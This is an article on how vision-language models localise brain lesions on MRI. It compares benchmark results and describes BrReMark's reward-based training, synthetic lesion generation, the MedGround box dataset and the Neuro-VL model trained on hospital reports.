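General medical training does not reliably improve localisation and may make it worse. Li, Xu and colleagues tested general and medical models on NOVA and on public scans of brain tumours and strokes. The last row of the table gives the results for their own model, BrReMark, which they trained to write bounding boxes.

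| Model | Tumours and strokes, mAP@30 | NOVA, mAP@30 | NOVA, abnormalities found (of 1,068) | NOVA, false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (general) | 55.2 | 37.0 | 397 | 525 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 11.5 | 21.2 | 227 | 651 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (general) | 21.2 | 11.4 | 125 | 919 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 14.1 | 15.1 | 161 | 617 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 4.2 | 6.6 | 96 | 1,122 |
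| MedVLM-R1 (medical) | 4.4 | 5.3 | 58 | 831 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 5.0 | 5.2 | 56 | 836 |
| BrReMark (medical, trained on boxes) | 64.9 | 33.1 | 353 | 285 |

In most of these comparisons, the models differ in size and design as well as in medical training. The fairest comparison is between Lingshu-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because Lingshu's developers started from Qwen2.5-VL. Lingshu-7B found only a quarter as many abnormalities on NOVA as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table has no matching general model for HuatuoGPT-Vision or MedVLM-R1. HuatuoGPT-Vision did better on NOVA than InternVL3.5, a general model.

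On SLAKE, *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* found a smaller gap between the same two models. Lingshu-7B had a mean IoU of 0.07 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 0.11, about what a box in the centre of every image would score.

The same study shows that medical training can damage localisation. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,765 medical questions and answers. Accuracy on closed SLAKE questions rose from 64.6 to 77.1 per cent, but the model no longer gave a readable box for any of 418 requests. Adding requests with shuffled boxes to the training data restored readable boxes, but they barely overlapped the true ones, with a mean IoU of 0.02. When requests with true boxes made up 15 per cent of the training data, the mean IoU rose to almost 0.4 and accuracy on closed questions was 78.4 per cent.

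A model can therefore learn medical answers and keep its ability to draw boxes if its training includes some correct boxes. The test mostly involved locating organs such as the liver, in images from the same collection as the training data, so it does not show that the skill extends to rare lesions. The result also may not explain Lingshu's weakness, because Lingshu-7B had not lost the box format. It still drew 892 boxes on NOVA, but 94 per cent of them were wrong.

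### Marking a region and rechecking it

BrReMark is a retrained Lingshu-7B that reads a scan in two turns. In the first, it outputs a suspected finding and a bounding box, or no box if the scan looks normal. Software draws the box on the image. In the second turn, the model uses the marked image to check that finding and give a diagnosis.

The second turn does not produce a new box, so rechecking can correct the diagnosis but not a misplaced box. Li, Xu and colleagues did not test a version without this turn, so its contribution is unknown.

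The model was trained on about 3,700 cases from seven public collections, six of tumours or strokes and one of healthy people. For each patient with a lesion, the training data used a slice where the lesion was largest. The model first learned the two-turn format by imitating examples that Gemini 2.0 Flash had written when given the correct answers.

Reinforcement learning followed. The model wrote six replies to each image, and each reply earned a reward with three parts:

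r = format (0 to 0.4) + box (the IoU, up to 0.5) + text (0 to 1)

The format part checks that the reply has the required structure. Lingshu-32B scores the text against a reference diagnosis. The text score is zero if the reply names the wrong MRI sequence, and the total score is zero if it reports a lesion on a healthy scan.

Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the six replies, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

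| IoU of the box | Box reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | +1.2 |

The box with an IoU of 0.8 earns the same reward as the one with 0.5, so training doesn't push the model to tighten its boxes beyond 0.5. If all six boxes missed the lesion, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that image. This kind of training can strengthen a skill the model shows occasionally, but it cannot easily teach the model to find a lesion it always misses.

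On NOVA, BrReMark drew 285 false boxes, 46 per cent fewer than the 525 drawn by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model ten times its size. It also found fewer abnormalities, 353 against 397, but 55 per cent of its boxes were correct, compared with 43 per cent for the larger model.

Part of the reduction comes from marking fewer images. BrReMark's format allows one box per image, and the model drew 638 boxes on 906 images, so it apparently left 268 unmarked, all from patients with a diagnosis. The penalty for inventing lesions on healthy scans may have made the model call too many scans normal.

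BrReMark also drew loose boxes on NOVA. Its mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 13.3 per cent, against 21.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On tumours and strokes, BrReMark scored 37.5 at the same threshold and Qwen scored 25.6. Because Qwen's score fell much less on NOVA, most of BrReMark's 24-point drop seems to come from the narrow range of diseases in its training rather than from NOVA being harder. However, the public tumour and stroke collections might also have been in Qwen's training data.

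BrReMark diagnosed NOVA cases no better than its base model, Lingshu-7B. It was right in 10.4 per cent of cases and Lingshu-7B in 11.1 per cent, a difference of about six cases. On tumours and strokes, the same training had raised accuracy from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent.

A model with tools but no extra training can score higher than BrReMark on NOVA. In *GAZE*, Gemini 3 Flash reached an mAP@30 of 58.2 with viewer tools and literature search, compared with BrReMark's 33.1, though the two studies calculate mAP differently. BrReMark has only 7 billion parameters and needs two turns per scan, so it could suit a hospital that has to run the model on its own computers.

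### Lesions pasted into healthy brains

Some of BrReMark's training scans were synthetic. Li, Xu and colleagues made them as follows:

1. They took a label map of a healthy brain, a three-dimensional image in which every point carries the name of a structure instead of a brightness.
2. They pasted in the outline of a real lesion from one of the six patient collections. The software favoured deep positions, so that the lesion would not cross the edge of the brain.
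3. SynthSeg, a program for generating artificial brain scans, turned the map into a scan with random contrast. It kept the lesion's brightness within the range seen in real patients.

This gives an exact bounding box without an annotator, but not a true diagnosis, because no patient has the disease shown. The team therefore used these scans only in reinforcement learning and switched off the reward for text.

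| Version of BrReMark | Tumours and strokes, mAP@30 | NOVA, mAP@30 | NOVA, mAP@50 | NOVA, false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.9 | 33.1 | 13.3 | 285 |
| Without synthetic scans | 60.3 | 29.9 | 8.8 | 388 |
| Without the box reward | 51.0 | 23.3 | 6.9 | 513 |

Li, Xu and colleagues call the synthetic scans pivotal for unfamiliar images. But at the 0.3 threshold, the scans added 3.2 points on NOVA and 4.6 on familiar diseases (tumours and strokes), so they seem to have improved localisation generally. The evidence that they especially help with unfamiliar images is stronger at the 0.5 threshold, where the gains were 4.5 points on NOVA and 2.5 on the familiar diseases. Without results from repeated training runs, it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

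The box reward mattered more than the synthetic scans. Without the box reward, the model still scored 23.3 on NOVA, compared with 5.2 for Lingshu-7B before training, so the rest of the training, including the imitation stage with its correct boxes, accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain.

The method puts synthetic lesions in new places, but their outlines all come from collections of tumours and strokes. It therefore cannot show the model the shape of a disease missing from those collections.

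### Lesions invented from scratch

*Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection* (Roberts, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for outlines of real lesions. Its software draws random lesions of three broad kinds into label maps from 1,033 healthy young adults. Some follow the white-matter tracts, as small-vessel disease does, some follow the territory of an artery, as strokes do, and others are local patches anywhere in the brain, like tumours. The software can also push the surrounding tissue aside, as a growing tumour would.

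It renders each brain twice with the same contrast, resolution and noise, once with the lesion and once without. The difference between the two images shows exactly what the lesion changed. A network trained without any real scans learns to predict the healthy structures beneath the lesion and how much brighter or darker each point is than it should be.

This network is a three-dimensional segmentation model, not a VLM, and it produces a map instead of a box. The table compares its Dice scores with those of the same network trained without lesions.

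| Real test scans | Trained with invented lesions | Trained without lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke, T1 | 0.369 | 0.184 |
| Glioma, T1 | 0.537 | 0.228 |
| Glioma, T2 | 0.657 | 0.462 |
| Glioma, FLAIR | 0.622 | 0.494 |
| White-matter lesions, T1 | 0.229 | 0.072 |
| White-matter lesions, FLAIR | 0.259 | 0.255 |
| PRES, FLAIR | 0.225 | 0.205 |

T1, T2 and FLAIR are MRI sequences. The invented lesions clearly helped with strokes and gliomas, two conditions that many real training scans already cover. The gain was only 0.02 for PRES (posterior reversible encephalopathy syndrome), a form of brain swelling and the least common condition in the table. The use of FLAIR may be part of the reason, since the gain on white-matter lesions also nearly vanished with that sequence. The PRES test had only 43 scans, with slices 6 millimetres thick.

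All these scores are somewhat optimistic because the benchmark sets the cut-off for each collection using the test cases themselves. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the network can detect only conditions that resemble its synthetic lesions. It would probably miss a disease that shrinks or malforms a structure without leaving a distinct patch.

The same generator could supply a VLM with unlimited scans and exact boxes, but Roberts and colleagues did not try this. Outside brain MRI, *Synthetic Vasculature and Pathology Enhance Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) trained VLMs on 100,000 synthetic pairs of retinal images and texts. It reports that they located signs of disease correctly, but its target, diabetic retinopathy, is common. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) studied rare conditions, generating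 varied images of a gut lesion from a single reference picture. The images improved AI classifiers and helped novice doctors recognise the lesions. This helps with naming a disease, but does not establish that a model would put a box in the right place.

### Boxes from existing outlines

Many medical datasets contain exact outlines of organs or lesions but almost no text. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedGround*, turned eight of them into 35,480 examples, each with an image, a description and one or more boxes. Software draws the tightest box around each outline and calculates its size, shape and position. A VLM receives these facts and describes the target, including features such as its texture and location. The boxes come from the outlines, so the VLM's weakness in localisation does not affect their placement.

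Three automatic checks follow:

- The reply must have the right format and valid coordinates.
- The words must match the outline. For example, the software rejects "large" for a small region and chest terms in a description of a skin image.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the image with the box and decides whether the description fits that region and no other.

Together, the format and wording checks removed only about 2 per cent of the training examples. Gemini removed another 17 per cent, leaving 81 per cent. On chest X-rays, Gemini initially accepted 89 per cent of left-or-right descriptions, and 97 per cent after a reminder that left and right are reversed in the images.

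Three trained annotators then reviewed the test examples, and at least two accepted 78 per cent of them. The acceptance rate was 95 per cent for skin lesions but below 50 per cent for three of the microscope collections, where a description often fitted several cells equally well. Zhang and colleagues tested only on the accepted examples. They trained on examples that had passed only the automatic checks, so about a fifth of the training data may be faulty.

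| Model | Skin lesions, before and after | Fetal ultrasound, before and after | Chest CT, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.9 → 83.0 | 0.1 → 77.1 | 1.3 → 30.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.7 → 86.4 | 21.0 → 81.0 | 11.1 → 30.1 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 54.8 → 84.2 | 15.4 → 79.0 | 6.6 → 36.3 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 54.5 → 81.2 | 22.0 → 80.6 | 3.0 → 39.3 |

The figures are IoU-based accuracy scores in per cent. Before this training, Lingshu-7B beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all eight collections, the reverse of the result on NOVA. Coordinate formats could explain this, because MedGround uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 while Qwen2.5-VL normally writes pixels. If pixel coordinates from an image 256 pixels wide were read on MedGround's scale, every box would shrink into the top left corner. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts to suit each model, which may have prevented the problem, but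 a score of 0.1 per cent looks more like a format error than poor perception.

If so, some of Qwen2.5-VL's large gain came from learning the scale. Qwen3-VL already uses that scale and still improved by 60 points on ultrasound and 19 on CT, so the training taught more than the scale.

The descriptions themselves seem to help. In one test, a model had to locate two different targets in the same image and got credit only if both boxes were right. On chest CT, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 5.9 per cent without training, 5.8 after training with category names alone, and 18.0 after training with full descriptions.

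The evidence on unseen settings is more limited. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on QaTa-COV19, a set of chest X-rays kept out of training, and describe the improvements as "substantial and consistent" without giving numbers in the text. The images were of a new type and came from a new source, but the disease was not new, because the training data included CT scans showing COVID-19.

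Zhang and colleagues trained the models in this comparison with LoRA. In tests by Cui and colleagues, segmentation models tuned with LoRA lost 0.028 in IoU on mildly altered images and 0.065 on severely altered ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test altered images.

For rare diseases, the larger limit is the supply of outlined images. MedGround's training data includes no MRI, and 60 per cent of it is fetal ultrasound. The method makes existing annotations more useful, but somebody still has to outline a rare lesion before the software can describe it.

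### Reports from a whole hospital system

Radiologists write a report for almost every scan, including scans of rare diseases. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, used such scans and reports to train Neuro-VL. They collected 961,683 head and neck MRI and CT examinations from 440,236 patients at Michigan Medicine, a university health system, and trained the model on 911,506 of them without hand-drawn bounding boxes.

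The image encoder learned to match each examination with its report. One of its output vectors had to match a sentence about a single finding and another the whole summary, so recognising only the general type of case was not enough. The team then connected the encoder to Qwen3-8B, a language model, and trained the combination on 740,000 questions and answers that GPT-5 models wrote from the reports. They also trained it on a further 230,000 examples to compare scans taken at different times.

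Zhao and colleagues tested Neuro-VL on NeuroBench, their own benchmark, which combines held-out Michigan scans with 24 public datasets. It beat GPT-5.4 in 16 of 17 combinations of task and data source, with an average lead of 15.9 percentage points across all 17. The table shows only the localisation results on outside data.

| Outside scans | Source of the right answers | Neuro-VL (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
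|---|---|---|---|
| MR-RATE (MRI) | Radiology reports | 81.2 | 51.5 |
| CTRG (CT) | Radiology reports | 89.4 | 71.7 |
| 17 research collections (MRI) | Outlines of lesions | 91.2 | 91.9 |

The last row is a plain average over the collections with localisation questions. Neuro-VL had no advantage on these questions, which may have been too easy to separate the models because Zhao and colleagues used only lesions above the median size in each collection. In the other two rows, Neuro-VL may also have benefited from familiar wording, since GPT-5 models wrote those questions as well as its training questions.

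These percentages are not comparable with box scores, because a localisation question in NeuroBench asks for an anatomical region. There are usually six options, so guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time. If a lesion 60 pixels wide lay in the left frontal lobe and a model placed a box of the same size 60 pixels away, still in that lobe, "left frontal lobe" would be correct but the IoU would be 0. The study's closest equivalent to a box measurement is a test of tumour size, which does not measure position. Neuro-VL's average error on that test was between 7 and 9 millimetres in each direction.

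Neuro-VL was much harder to mislead about location than GPT-5.4. Zhao and colleagues asked both models to describe the main abnormality in 246 brain MRI examinations showing a glioma or a stroke, and gave either the right or a wrong location in the request. When the location was wrong, Neuro-VL's success rate fell from 100 to 91.5 per cent, and GPT-5.4's fell to 57.7 per cent.

The 100 per cent score is weak evidence of perception, because a model could reach it by repeating the location in the request. The result with wrong locations is more informative, since repeating them would score zero. However, Neuro-VL had an advantage because its training included requests with false assumptions and replies that corrected them. Training can evidently teach a model to resist misleading requests, but the test covered only two common conditions.

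The training also reduced false findings on normal scans, which NOVA cannot measure. When the request wrongly implied an abnormality in a particular place, Neuro-VL avoided reporting one in 97.3 per cent of cases, compared with 51.4 per cent for GPT-5.4.

Zhao and colleagues break down some results by broad diagnostic category, such as tumours or vascular disease, but not by how rare a disease is. Even an archive this large may hold few examples of each rare disease. At five patients per million people, a random sample of 440,000 people would include about two with the average rare disease. A specialist hospital will see more patients with rare brain diseases than a random sample would include, but perhaps not many more with each disease.

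Neuro-VL's weights are public, so other researchers could test it on rare diseases. NOVA would need changes before it could be used for this, because it provides single slices and requires bounding boxes, while Neuro-VL was trained on whole examinations and describes locations in words.
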